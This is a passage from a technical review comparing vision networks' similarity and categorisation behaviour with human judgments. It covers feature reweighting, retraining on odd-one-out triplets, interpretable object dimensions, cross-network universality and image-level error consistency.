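A low unfitted score leaves open whether the network lacks the right features or merely has them in the wrong proportions. To find out, Peterson and colleagues gave each feature its own weight. The similarity of images i and j becomes a weighted dot product:

s(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

Here fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i, and wₖ is the weight of that feature. Suppose a network has two features, one for animals and one for green. Their values are 1 and 3 for a lizard, 0 and 3 for a fern, and 1 and 0 for a lion. With both weights at 1, the similarity is 9 for the lizard and the fern, 1 for the lizard and the lion, and 0 for the fern and the lion, so the lion is the odd one out. If the feature values stay the same but the weight for green drops to 0.1, the similarity of the lizard and the fern falls to 0.9 while that of the lizard and the lion stays at 1,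 so the fern becomes the odd one out.

With thousands of features, a program has to find the weights:

1. For each pair of images, it multiplies the two images' values on every feature. VGG's last layer before the output has 4,096 features, so each pair gives 4,096 products.
2. It treats these products as predictors in a regression, with the average human rating of the pair as the outcome.
3. It finds the weights by ridge regression, which here means minimising Σ (rating − s(i,j))² + λ Σₖ wₖ².
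4. It chooses λ by how well the weights predict left-out data.

The choice of left-out data matters a great deal. Peterson and colleagues' main test left out pairs. The pair "lion, tiger" might be missing from the fitting data while dozens of other pairs with the same lion and the same tiger remain, so the weights can adapt to those particular photographs. In a stricter test, they left out whole images, so that no photograph appeared in both the fitting and the test data. The table gives the share of variance explained by VGG's features, with the reliability of the ratings for comparison:

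| Image set | Reliability of ratings | Unweighted | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Reweighting helped on new images in every set, but much less than on new pairs of images already used to fit the weights. The average gain over the unweighted features was 0.12 for new images and 0.31 for new pairs, so about three fifths of the improvement on new pairs depended on reusing the same photographs.

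Jozwik and colleagues had noticed this weakness in the 2016 version of the method, so they left out eight of their 92 photographs at a time when fitting the weights. They also asked what the reweighted features still lacked. Other volunteers had described the 92 objects with visual features, such as "eye" or "red", and with categories at several levels, such as "great dane", "face" and "organism". The researchers turned these descriptions into models and weighted them in the same way as the features of AlexNet and VGG. The last layer of each network matched people's similarity judgments better than most of the visual-feature models did. But all the category models, except the one that used only the narrowest categories, matched the judgments better than any layer of either network. Adding a network layer to the full category model didn't improve the match.

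The category models had an advantage because they started from human descriptions instead of pixels, and because most of the people whose judgments they predicted said they had sorted by category. The comparison still helps show that the networks fell short on broad categories such as animals and artefacts, where Peterson and colleagues' maps were also wrong. VGG made far fewer labelling errors than AlexNet but predicted the arrangements no better.

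### From separate weights to a linear transformation

A separate weight for each feature can only stretch or shrink it. A linear transformation can also mix features, since each new feature is a weighted sum of all the old ones. If W is the table of weights, an image's representation x becomes Wx, and the similarity of two images becomes (Wxᵢ) · (Wxⱼ). When no weight wₖ is negative, the earlier weighted dot product is the special case where W has √wₖ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With 768 features, the full table has 589,824 weights instead of 768, so it needs much more data.

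The THINGS triplets supply the data, but they contain choices instead of ratings. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore turned the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. The probability that a person finds a and b the closest pair among i, j and k is

p(a,b) = exp(s(a,b)) / (exp(s(i,j)) + exp(s(i,k)) + exp(s(j,k)))

In the lizard example, similarities of 1, 0.9 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, so the lizard and the lion are the most likely pair, but only slightly ahead of the next. Fitting the model raises the probabilities of the pairs that people chose, again with a penalty on large weights.

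Muttenthaler and colleagues split the objects into two groups so that the test triplets contained only objects not used in the fitting. On these triplets, image-text contrastive networks and a very large classifier trained on Google's JFT-3B collection reached 60% to 61.5%, about four fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. These networks were clearly ahead of ImageNet networks after fitting, though they hadn't been consistently ahead before. The transformations also brought networks closer to people on two sets of photographs for which other researchers had collected judgments with the arrangement method, although the fitting used no data from either set.

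More training images may not close the rest of the gap. The image-text networks had learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet ended up with nearly the same scores. A model fitted directly to the human choices, with no access to pixels, reached about 64%, so there was more to predict. (That model describes each object by a short list of interpretable dimensions and can't handle new images.)

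### What a successful refit shows

A fitted transformation applies the same weights to every image and contains no stored answers for new ones. If it improves the match on new images, the features must already have contained information relevant to the human judgments, in a form that a weighted sum could extract. When Peterson and colleagues shuffled the features and fitted again, the new weights explained no more than 1% of the variance, so the fitting procedure alone doesn't account for the match.

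The reweighted similarities also predicted behaviour outside the rating task. Peterson and colleagues grouped new photographs by either the original or the reweighted similarities and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. The experiment had 2,880 participants across all conditions. People learned the groups more easily when they were based on the reweighted similarities.

The network may not have the same features as people, though. If nearly every animal in a set has fur, extra weight on a fur feature will work almost as well as extra weight on an animal feature, but not for animals without fur, such as lizards. This could explain why weights often fail outside the domain they were fitted on. Weights fitted on animals explained 2% of the variance for furniture, compared with 19% for the unweighted features. Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted on any five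 of the domains predict the sixth well, but their results are hard to explain if this was a true test of transfer. The figure for fruits, 0.63, is higher than the figure from weights fitted on fruits themselves, and the figure for animals, the easiest domain, is the lowest.

Reweighting can also make features less useful for classification. When Peterson and colleagues classified 1,740 photographs of 19 kinds of animal in 2016, performance fell from 0.94 with the original VGG features to 0.89 with the reweighted ones. Features that matter little to human similarity judgments can still help to tell a leopard from a cougar.

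### Retraining the network

Refitting adjusts a network's output without changing the network itself. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used human judgments to retrain whole networks. Retraining takes far more judgments than people can supply, so they had a network produce most of them. They fitted a linear transformation of an image-text network's features to the THINGS triplets, creating a "teacher" that scored 61.7%. They then used the teacher's features to sort ImageNet's photographs into broad clusters, and drew triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher computed a probability for each possible choice, and they trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

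To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people at three levels. Some triplets contained objects from broadly different categories, some required fine distinctions within one category, and some had two images from one category and a third from outside it. These are the networks' scores, in per cent:

| Triplets | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement between people |
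|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Category boundary | 82.0 to 93.7 for classifiers and image-text networks; 70.4 for a captioning network | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The scores before retraining fit the older findings well. Classifiers were excellent at category boundaries, which their training rewards, but one of them was barely above chance on broadly different categories, where retraining helped most. That classifier had placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, but after retraining it placed them close to other animals.

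A network can score above the agreement between people without judging similarity better than they do. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each network with the majority choice, but for the human figure they compared one person at a time with the majority of the others. Each person has some quirks, so a network that captures the common view can match the majority more often than a typical person does.

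Retraining also made the networks' uncertainty more closely related to how long people took to respond. For triplets from broadly different categories, the correlation between the two rose from at most 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. In 32 of 40 tests, retraining also made the networks better at recognising new categories from a single example of each. The 2016 reweighting, by contrast, had made classification worse, perhaps because it did less to preserve the distinctions that a network had already learned.

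Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that take both images and text, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did about as well as the better image networks that hadn't been retrained, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained multimodal Qwen3-VL models of three sizes on human choices from a larger version of the THINGS data, which has 4.70 million judgments and an estimated ceiling of 68.74%. For each training triplet, they used a model of human judgments to estimate which property, such as being metallic, most influenced the choice. A language model then wrote a reason based on that property, and they trained the Qwen models to give the reason followed by the choice.

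The untrained models scored 37–41% on held-out triplets when asked for an immediate answer and 52–55% when asked to reason step by step. Training raised the scores to 56–57%. In the largest model, training improved on step-by-step reasoning only slightly, from 55.4% to 56.2%. All three trained models scored lower than the 60% or more that a linear transformation of an image-text network's features reached in 2022, though on different test triplets.

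Nobody asked the participants why they chose as they did, so the reasons that E and colleagues say their method teaches models are reconstructions. Naming the supposedly decisive property in the prompt, without training, lowered the smallest model's score from 53.4% to 49.0%. The prompt was therefore no substitute for training, but this result doesn't show how much of the benefit of training comes from the written reasons and how much from training on many human choices.

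### Differences between individuals

Nearly all of these scores compare networks with data pooled across people, although no two people judge similarity in quite the same way. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate model to each of eight people, who had all arranged the same 100 photographs on a screen. They started from DreamSim, a network already trained to match the judgments of people in general, and fitted a weight for each of its 1,792 features. A penalty pulled the weights towards 1 instead of 0, so each person's model stayed close to the general one unless there was strong evidence for a difference.

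The average correlation with a person's own judgments rose from 0.245 to 0.314 on photographs left out of the fitting, and it rose for all eight people. Some of that gain may come from what the eight had in common, since they all did the same task with the same photographs. But the personal models also captured differences between people. The more alike two people's judgments were, the more alike their models tended to be, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 28 pairs.

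Chong and colleagues used fMRI to compare how the same people's visual cortex responded to the same photographs. People with similar judgments did not have noticeably more similar responses, but with eight people, a modest relation would be easy to miss.

### Whether there is one similarity to match

Similarity may vary even for one person. Roads and Love give the example of a beer bottle, which can seem similar to cigarettes because both are age-restricted, and to a soda because both are drinks. If similarity were distance on a single map, the beer would have to be close to both, so the cigarettes and the soda could not be far apart.

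Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that people's similarity judgments don't behave like distances on a map, because they depend on context and can be asymmetric. Someone might agree that a pony is like a horse but hesitate to say that a horse is like a pony. Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that a map could still predict judgments very well if the weights on its dimensions changed with the context. On that view, the weights that Peterson and colleagues fitted may partly reflect the task. People who see only fruit probably attend to what distinguishes one fruit from another, and some features of a network trained on 1,000 categories will then count for too much. Peterson and colleagues suggest this explanation. If it is right, scores computed without fitted weights make networks look less human than they are.

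Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model along these lines. In the weighted dot product, it amounts to replacing each fixed weight wₖ with one that depends on a context image c. Their version also mixes features:

s(i,j | c) = xᵢᵀ A(c) xⱼ

The matrix A(c) determines which combinations of features count, and a small network computes it from the context image. In one example, the triplet is a dog, a horse pulling a cart, and a canoe. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two images show vehicles. With a deer as context, the new model picks the canoe, as people did.

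Across six networks, the context-sensitive model scored about 8 to 9 percentage points higher than a refitted model without context. With a network that Muttenthaler and colleagues' method had already retrained, for example, the score rose from 59.5% to 68.5%. (The "up to 15%" in the study's summary is a relative improvement.)

The way Born and colleagues built their triplets gives a simpler explanation for at least part of this gain. They used Roads and Love's data, in which people picked the two images most similar to a central one. Each triplet combined the two chosen images with one that the person had not chosen, and the central image served as the context. The "odd one out" is therefore always the image that the person found least similar to the central one. A model can find it by comparing each of the three with the central image, using a fixed similarity measure. The formula allows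 this, because if A(c) is built from the context image's own representation, s(i,j | c) becomes (xᵢ · x_c) × (xⱼ · x_c), which is normally highest for the two images closest to the context. The model without context had no access to the central image, so it couldn't make these comparisons. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may introduce regularities, and that nobody asked participants how similar the two chosen images were to each other.

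A clearer test keeps the three images the same and changes only the basis of comparison. For *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million such judgments on some 24,000 triplets of generated images. People chose the odd one out by a named criterion, such as colour, pose or background, and usually judged each triplet by about ten different criteria. A single similarity score gives the same odd one out every time, so it must be wrong for some criteria whenever people's choice depends on the criterion. Even when told which criterion to use, the strongest current vision-language models often disagreed with people. A model trained on the new judgments came considerably closer. The data show that people can change the basis of comparison on request, but it is harder to establish how they choose one when nobody tells them which to use.

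None of this work tests whether people judge image i to be more like image j than j is like i. The dot products, Born and colleagues' matrix and Wang and colleagues' model all give s(i,j) and s(j,i) the same value by design. A matrix without that restriction could represent an asymmetry, but researchers couldn't fit it using odd-one-out choices, which show which two images a person finds most alike but not which of the two served as the standard.

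## Which properties of objects people and networks both represent

A similarity score measures how much a network and people agree, but not which properties they agree on. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared people's similarity judgments for the THINGS objects with the features of VGG-16, the ImageNet classifier that Peterson and colleagues also used. The two resulting tables of similarities correlated at 0.55. A network might get that score by grouping animals as people do but ignoring colour, or by doing the reverse. To tell such cases apart, researchers split each table into a few dimensions, such as "animal" or "red", and compare the dimensions.

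### Splitting a table of similarities into dimensions

Suppose three objects have these values on two dimensions, with 0 meaning that the property is absent:

| Object | Animal | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Crow | 2 | 0 |
| Ladybird | 2 | 1 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 2 |

The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their values. It is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4 for the crow and the ladybird, 2 for the ladybird and the fire engine, and 0 for the crow and the fire engine. The formula that Muttenthaler and colleagues used to turn similarities into probabilities gives about an 87% chance that a person pairs the crow with the ladybird, leaving the fire engine as the odd one out.

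Researchers have to work backwards from the similarities to the dimensions. In this example, only one solution has two dimensions and no negative values. The crow and the fire engine have a similarity of 0, so they can't share a dimension. Each has a similarity of 4 to itself, so each has a value of 2 on its own dimension. The ladybird has a similarity of 4 to the crow and 2 to the fire engine, so its value is 2 on the crow's dimension and 1 on the fire engine's.

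If negative values were allowed, many other solutions would fit equally well. For example, (1.41, 1.41) for the crow, (0.71, 2.12) for the ladybird and (−1.41, 1.41) for the fire engine give the same similarities, but both dimensions mix "animal" with "red", which makes them hard to name.

The calculation produces only columns of numbers, one for each dimension. People name a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it, and they can choose the wrong name because those objects may share more than one property.

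### The dimensions behind people's choices

In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) developed this approach for odd-one-out choices. They gave each of the 1,854 objects random values on 90 dimensions, then adjusted the values to make people's choices more probable. A penalty on the sum of the values pushed unneeded ones towards zero. Forty-nine dimensions remained, and half the objects had non-zero values on 14 of them or fewer. Eleven more runs from other random starting values ended with 47 to 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 dimensions in one run matched dimensions in another with a correlation of at least 0.8.

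The full study, by Hebart and colleagues (2020), also found 49 dimensions. In a commentary on that study, *How the mind sees the world*, Riesenhuber (2020) notes that people named most of them easily and consistently, with labels such as "food-related" or "red". Six to 11 dimensions per object were enough to reach 95–99% of the model's performance. Other participants saw only example images that scored high or low on a dimension, then rated objects along it. Their ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of those objects, so the dimensions are meaningful to people as well as useful for fitting the data.

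The number of dimensions, 49, depends on the data, the fitting method and the task. The fMRI study *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* used a newer version with 66 dimensions, fitted to 4.7 million judgments, and Mahner and colleagues got 68 with a different fitting method. The task matters because people comparing three objects such as an abacus, a beetle and a bison can usually choose using broad properties. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that responses to natural scenes vary along thousands of dimensions, which different people share. The short list therefore describes the properties people use to compare everyday objects, and the visual system encodes much more.

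### The same method applied to a classifier

Mahner and colleagues computed VGG-16's odd-one-out choices for 20 million triplets, drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same kinds of object, and fitted dimensions to those choices as they had for people. This produced 70 dimensions. Many, such as "food-related", "round" and "green", looked similar to the human ones.

Two experts then sorted the dimensions without knowing which came from people and which from a network. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, meaning they concerned what an object is or what it is for. VGG-16's were more often visual, or a mixture of visual and semantic. Four other networks also tended to represent visual properties. This tendency was weakest in CLIP, but its training on text didn't remove it.

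When Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions directly with people's, they found clear differences. Some animals that scored high on the human "animal" dimension scored very low on the network's, while cages and mesh scored high, perhaps because photographs of animals often contain them. Earlier tests had supported the names given to the network's dimensions. Heat maps showed that the relevant parts of a photograph raised the score, and images generated to score as high as possible showed the named property. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly had the expected effect. But heat maps and generated images start from what a network responds to, so they are unlikely to reveal the animals it misses.

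These differences also affected choices. For 10 million triplets, the researchers removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most to each choice. In a sizable share of cases, people and VGG-16 picked the same odd one out based on very different dimensions.

This comparison may exaggerate the difference between people and networks, because it sets people's considered judgments against a network's unfitted features, which may contain semantic information but give it too little weight. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that people may rely mainly on visual properties when they simply recognise an object.

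### Which dimensions recur across 162 networks

For *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 162 networks to find out which dimensions many networks share. The set included classifiers, self-supervised networks, image-text contrastive networks and networks trained for other tasks, such as estimating depth. Each network processed 22,248 photographs, 12 for each kind of object in THINGS. The researchers then did the following for each network:

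1. They measured the distance d between every two photographs in the last layer before the output.
2. They converted each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ chosen separately for each network.
3. They found 50 non-negative dimensions whose dot products came as close as possible to those similarities.

This produced 8,100 dimensions. Each is a list of 22,248 values, one per photograph, so dimensions from different networks are directly comparable. The measure of agreement is the squared cosine:

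agreement = (a · b)² / ((a · a) × (b · b))

Suppose one network's "animal" dimension has the values 2, 2 and 0 for the crow, ladybird and fire engine, and another network's has 2, 1 and 0. Their agreement is 6² / (8 × 5), or 0.9. The first network's "animal" dimension also has an agreement of 0.1 with the "red" dimension (0, 1, 2) in the earlier table, because lists without negative numbers usually overlap a little. Mahner and colleagues shuffled the photographs to estimate this chance overlap, then corrected for it.

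Each dimension had exactly one partner in each other network, with pairs chosen to make total agreement as high as possible. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its 161 partners. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same network gave a typical agreement of only 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached about 64% of what was realistically possible.

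Online participants looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and said whether they shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. The majority label was "neither" for 78% of dimensions with low universality and 4% of those with high universality. Concepts, alone or combined with appearance, accounted for 80% of the highly universal dimensions. The share of purely visual dimensions was about the same at all levels of universality. Individual raters typically matched the majority label about two thirds of the time, so single labels are uncertain, but this disagreement can't explain a fall from 78% to 4%.

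A second analysis, which needed no raters, compared how much each dimension's scores varied between and within object categories. All 12 strawberry photographs should score high on a dimension that represents "strawberry", but their scores should vary on one that represents a blurred background. Differences between categories accounted for about 78% of the variance in the most universal tenth of dimensions and about 29% in the least universal tenth. They would account for only about 8% in a dimension unrelated to category, so even the least universal dimensions carry some information about what an object is.

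The dimensions that people couldn't interpret also mattered. Removing a dimension from a network's similarity table did about the same damage whether the dimension was universal or not. Scores computed from whole tables therefore depend heavily on properties that are specific to one network and that people can't name.

### Why some networks have more universal dimensions

Mahner and colleagues found no single factor that explained universality. A network's average universality was unrelated to its accuracy on ImageNet (a correlation of −0.04) and to its number of parameters (0.08). Architecture made no significant difference among 64 networks trained on the standard ImageNet task. Training on the larger ImageNet-21K collection also made no significant difference in a comparison of 12 matched networks. Seven CLIP networks trained on different web collections had unusually similar scores.

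Some of these comparisons involved too few networks to rule out a real effect. Self-supervised networks that learn by contrasting photographs, such as SimCLR, scored well above other self-supervised networks, but the difference among only ten networks was not quite statistically significant.

Training did matter in extreme cases. One group of 25 networks shared the same design and training images, but each network had learned a different visual task. Average scores for each type of task were low, from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the networks. Within the group, networks trained to classify objects or scenes scored highest, and those trained to remove noise from images scored lowest. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored about half as high as networks trained on varied objects. Universality thus seems to require reasonably broad training,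 but differences among broadly trained networks explain little of the remaining variation in scores.

Networks with more universal dimensions also matched biological vision better. A network's average universality correlated at 0.74 with how well its dimensions predicted activity in macaque IT cortex, and at 0.76 with how well they predicted people's odd-one-out choices. Part of both correlations may come from networks trained on very narrow tasks, if those networks score low on all three measures.

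Comparing dimensions within each network avoids that problem. The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices on average, and the other half predicted 37%. The difference was consistent but small, given that chance is 33% and the ceiling is about 67%. The universal half also predicted IT activity better.

Mahner and colleagues also tested nine networks that were further trained on human similarity judgments, and universality rose in eight. This might mean that becoming more like people makes a network more like other networks. But if the training used Muttenthaler and colleagues' "teacher", which was a refitted network, some of the gain could come from imitating another network.

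### Dimensions in models that also use language

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to two chatbot models, now several generations old. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw the photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5 received only the objects' names and short descriptions. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged, and the researchers derived 66 dimensions from each set of choices.

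Forty-two of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of ChatGPT's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This threshold is lenient, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Even so, ChatGPT's result shows that a system can recover many of the human dimensions from language alone.

Both models' dimensions were more often semantic than people's, whereas VGG-16's were less often so. Both models lacked the human dimensions for "red", "black" and "white". Their dimensions also divided objects into finer categories. ChatGPT, for example, had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock.

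How researchers obtain similarities from a model affects how well they match people's. Du and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL, an open model that takes images and text. On 48 objects, similarities derived from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, compared with only 0.42 for those computed from its image features. The features came only from the visual part of the model, whereas the answers also drew on what the language part had learned about objects.

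### The claim that networks converge on one representation

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that all capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. They also expect networks to favour simple solutions, which would further narrow the range of representations.

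Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more closely. Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and the caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many matched. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision networks, but the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. This is an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong or weak agreement.

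Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's width and depth can inflate such scores. When layers have many units relative to the number of images, even unrelated representations score well above zero on some measures, so wider networks look more alike than they are. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

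To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. From many shuffles they obtained a cutoff τ that chance scores exceed no more than about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below the cutoff. A raw score of 0.40 with a cutoff of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

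Linear CKA, a common measure of overall structure, rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85 after correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also supports this conclusion, because the trend weakened as the test required closer agreement on distances.

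Shared neighbours can also hide differences. In an example from *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a vision network may match a photograph of a car to a car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same model of car. The paper also reports that the link between better language models and closer agreement with vision networks weakens for more recent models.

The latest results appear to conflict. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations, and they expect larger networks to have the same problem. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found that a single rotation, which is a linear transformation, roughly maps one kind of model onto the other. But that study compared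 the directions inside each model that make it more likely to produce a given word or label. Models could agree on those directions and still arrange images and captions differently.

### What agreement among networks adds to a match with people

If many different networks share a dimension with people, the match is unlikely to be an accident of one network's design or training. But it is also harder to use as evidence for any particular design. If a classifier, a self-supervised network and CLIP all have a "food" dimension, we can't tell from that dimension which of them learns as people do.

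Agreement between networks may still help to identify the better models of human vision. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely vision networks resembled the one that performed best on ImageNet. Networks that resembled it more predicted human fMRI responses better and tended to be more accurate. The 162-network study by Mahner and colleagues, however, found no relation between universality and accuracy. Yu and colleagues measured agreement by using regression to predict one network's features from another's, while Mahner and colleagues matched 50 dimensions one by one, without fitting them to each other.

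Networks and people might share dimensions because both represent the same world. But people also took the photographs, chose the categories and wrote the captions from which many networks learn, and Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often set out to build human-like systems. The agreement is therefore not independent evidence that the shared dimensions come from the world itself. Networks can also agree with one another where they differ from people, as the five networks that leaned towards visual properties did.

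## Categorisation: the same choices and the same mistakes

Categorisation tasks have correct answers, unlike odd-one-out tasks, so experiments can compare people's mistakes with a network's. Mistakes are more informative than overall agreement because two observers who label nearly everything correctly will agree nearly all the time, even if they reach their answers differently.

### Four levels of agreement

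Suppose a person and a network each label 1,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. They can agree at four levels:

- They have equal accuracy if each gets, say, 900 right. Their 100 errors could still fall on entirely different photographs.
- They make the same confusions if they mix up the same categories about equally often, such as cats with dogs.
- The network matches the spread of human answers on an image if its probabilities match the shares of people who choose each label. If 70% of people answer "dog" and 30% "cat", the network's probabilities should be about 0.7 and 0.3.
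- They make errors on the same individual images if their mistakes coincide more often than chance would produce.

Confusion rates pool all the images in a category, so two observers can have the same rates even if one misclassifies dogs seen from behind and the other misclassifies dogs in the snow. Matching the distribution of people's answers on every image is much harder. A network that matched it, and sampled its own answers from that distribution, would agree with a typical person about as well as another person does at all the other levels.

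### People, monkeys and networks

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, tested whether agreement on objects extends to individual images. They made 2,400 greyscale pictures of 24 objects, each at a random position, size and angle against an unrelated background. Viewers saw a picture for a tenth of a second, then chose between two objects, such as a zebra and a dog. The 1,472 human participants completed more than 900,000 trials online. Five macaques, rewarded with juice, completed more than 800,000 on touchscreens in their home cages.

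Rajalingham and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to the more accurate Inception-v3. They kept each network's features and trained a new final step to tell the 24 objects apart.

They measured performance by

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. An observer who answers "camel" on 84% of camel trials and on 16% of other trials has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2. Subtracting the false alarms removes the advantage of someone who simply answers "camel" too often.

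They calculated d′ for each object, for each pair of objects, for each of 240 images, and for each of those images paired with each wrong alternative. For single images they subtracted the average for the object, so that a network got no credit for finding camels difficult in general. They then correlated each pattern with that of the 1,472 people and corrected for noise on both sides:

consistency = r(network, people) / √(reliability of network × reliability of people)

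| Level of detail | Five other people | Five monkeys | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Pairs of objects | 0.94 | 0.77 | about 0.8 |
| Images | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Images with each wrong alternative | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

At the level of objects, the network matched people about as well as the monkeys did, while a classifier working on raw pixels reached a consistency of only 0.40. At the level of images, the network was the best of the six but fell clearly behind the monkeys. Its consistency of 0.62 means it explained 38% of the explainable variance, compared with 59% for the monkeys. On the most detailed measure, even five other people reached only 0.77, so 0.77 is a fairer standard for the network than 1.

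The unusual pictures don't seem to be why the networks depart from the human pattern. Training Inception-v3 further on 6.9 million pictures made in the same way, but of other objects, didn't significantly improve the match, and training it only on such pictures made the match worse. Sampling the image more like a retina didn't help either. The size, position, angle and contrast of the object together explained only about 10% of the networks' departures from the human pattern.

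Those departures were also similar across networks. Copies of Inception-v3 trained from different random starting points shared 79% of the explainable variance in their departures, and networks of other designs shared 70% with it. Testing more networks of the same general kind was therefore unlikely to produce one that matched people. But among the ImageNet classifiers, a design's accuracy correlated at 0.97 with how well it matched people's image-level pattern, so it was reasonable in 2018 to hope that more accurate networks would eventually match people.

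### What a fitted model of human choices credits to the features

To measure the spread of answers on an image, researchers need many people to label it. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, collected 511,400 choices from 2,570 people, about 50 for each of 10,000 photographs. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, including cat, ship and truck. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so some remain ambiguous even when enlarged. According to an earlier version of the study, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019), people chose the official label 95% of the time on average, but the rate for individual images ranged from 9% to 100%.

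Battleday and colleagues used these choices to compare prototype and exemplar models, the two accounts of categorisation that Inbar and Golan later tested on typicality. Both models start from a weighted distance between the features of image y and those of a comparison point z:

d(y, z) = Σₖ (yₖ − zₖ)² / σₖ²

A small σₖ gives feature k more weight. Similarity is exp(−d), so it falls quickly as distance grows. In the prototype model, z is the average of the category's members. The exemplar model instead adds up the similarities to all 1,000 members. Either way, each category i gets a total similarity Sᵢ, and the predicted share of people who choose it is

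pᵢ = Sᵢ^γ / (S₁^γ + S₂^γ + … + S₁₀^γ)

If the similarities are 0.6 for bird, 0.3 for airplane and 0.1 for ship, with the rest near zero, the predicted share of people who answer "bird" is 60% when γ = 1 and 78% when γ = 2. Raising γ increases the predicted share for the best match.

They combined these models with five sets of features. Two came from AlexNet and the more accurate DenseNet, both classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's labels. The others were raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, and the features of a network trained without labels to generate images. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Both kinds of model predicted people's choices well from the classifiers' features and poorly from the other three sets. The image generator also had many layers of learned features, so depth alone doesn't explain the classifiers'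 success. Training on labels might explain it, since people supplied the labels.

The psychological models made a smaller difference. For photographs that nearly everyone labelled the same way, DenseNet's output probabilities predicted people's choices about as well as these models did. For ambiguous photographs, the best psychological models did better, and the best prototype model identified people's second most common answer about 3% more often than the output probabilities did.

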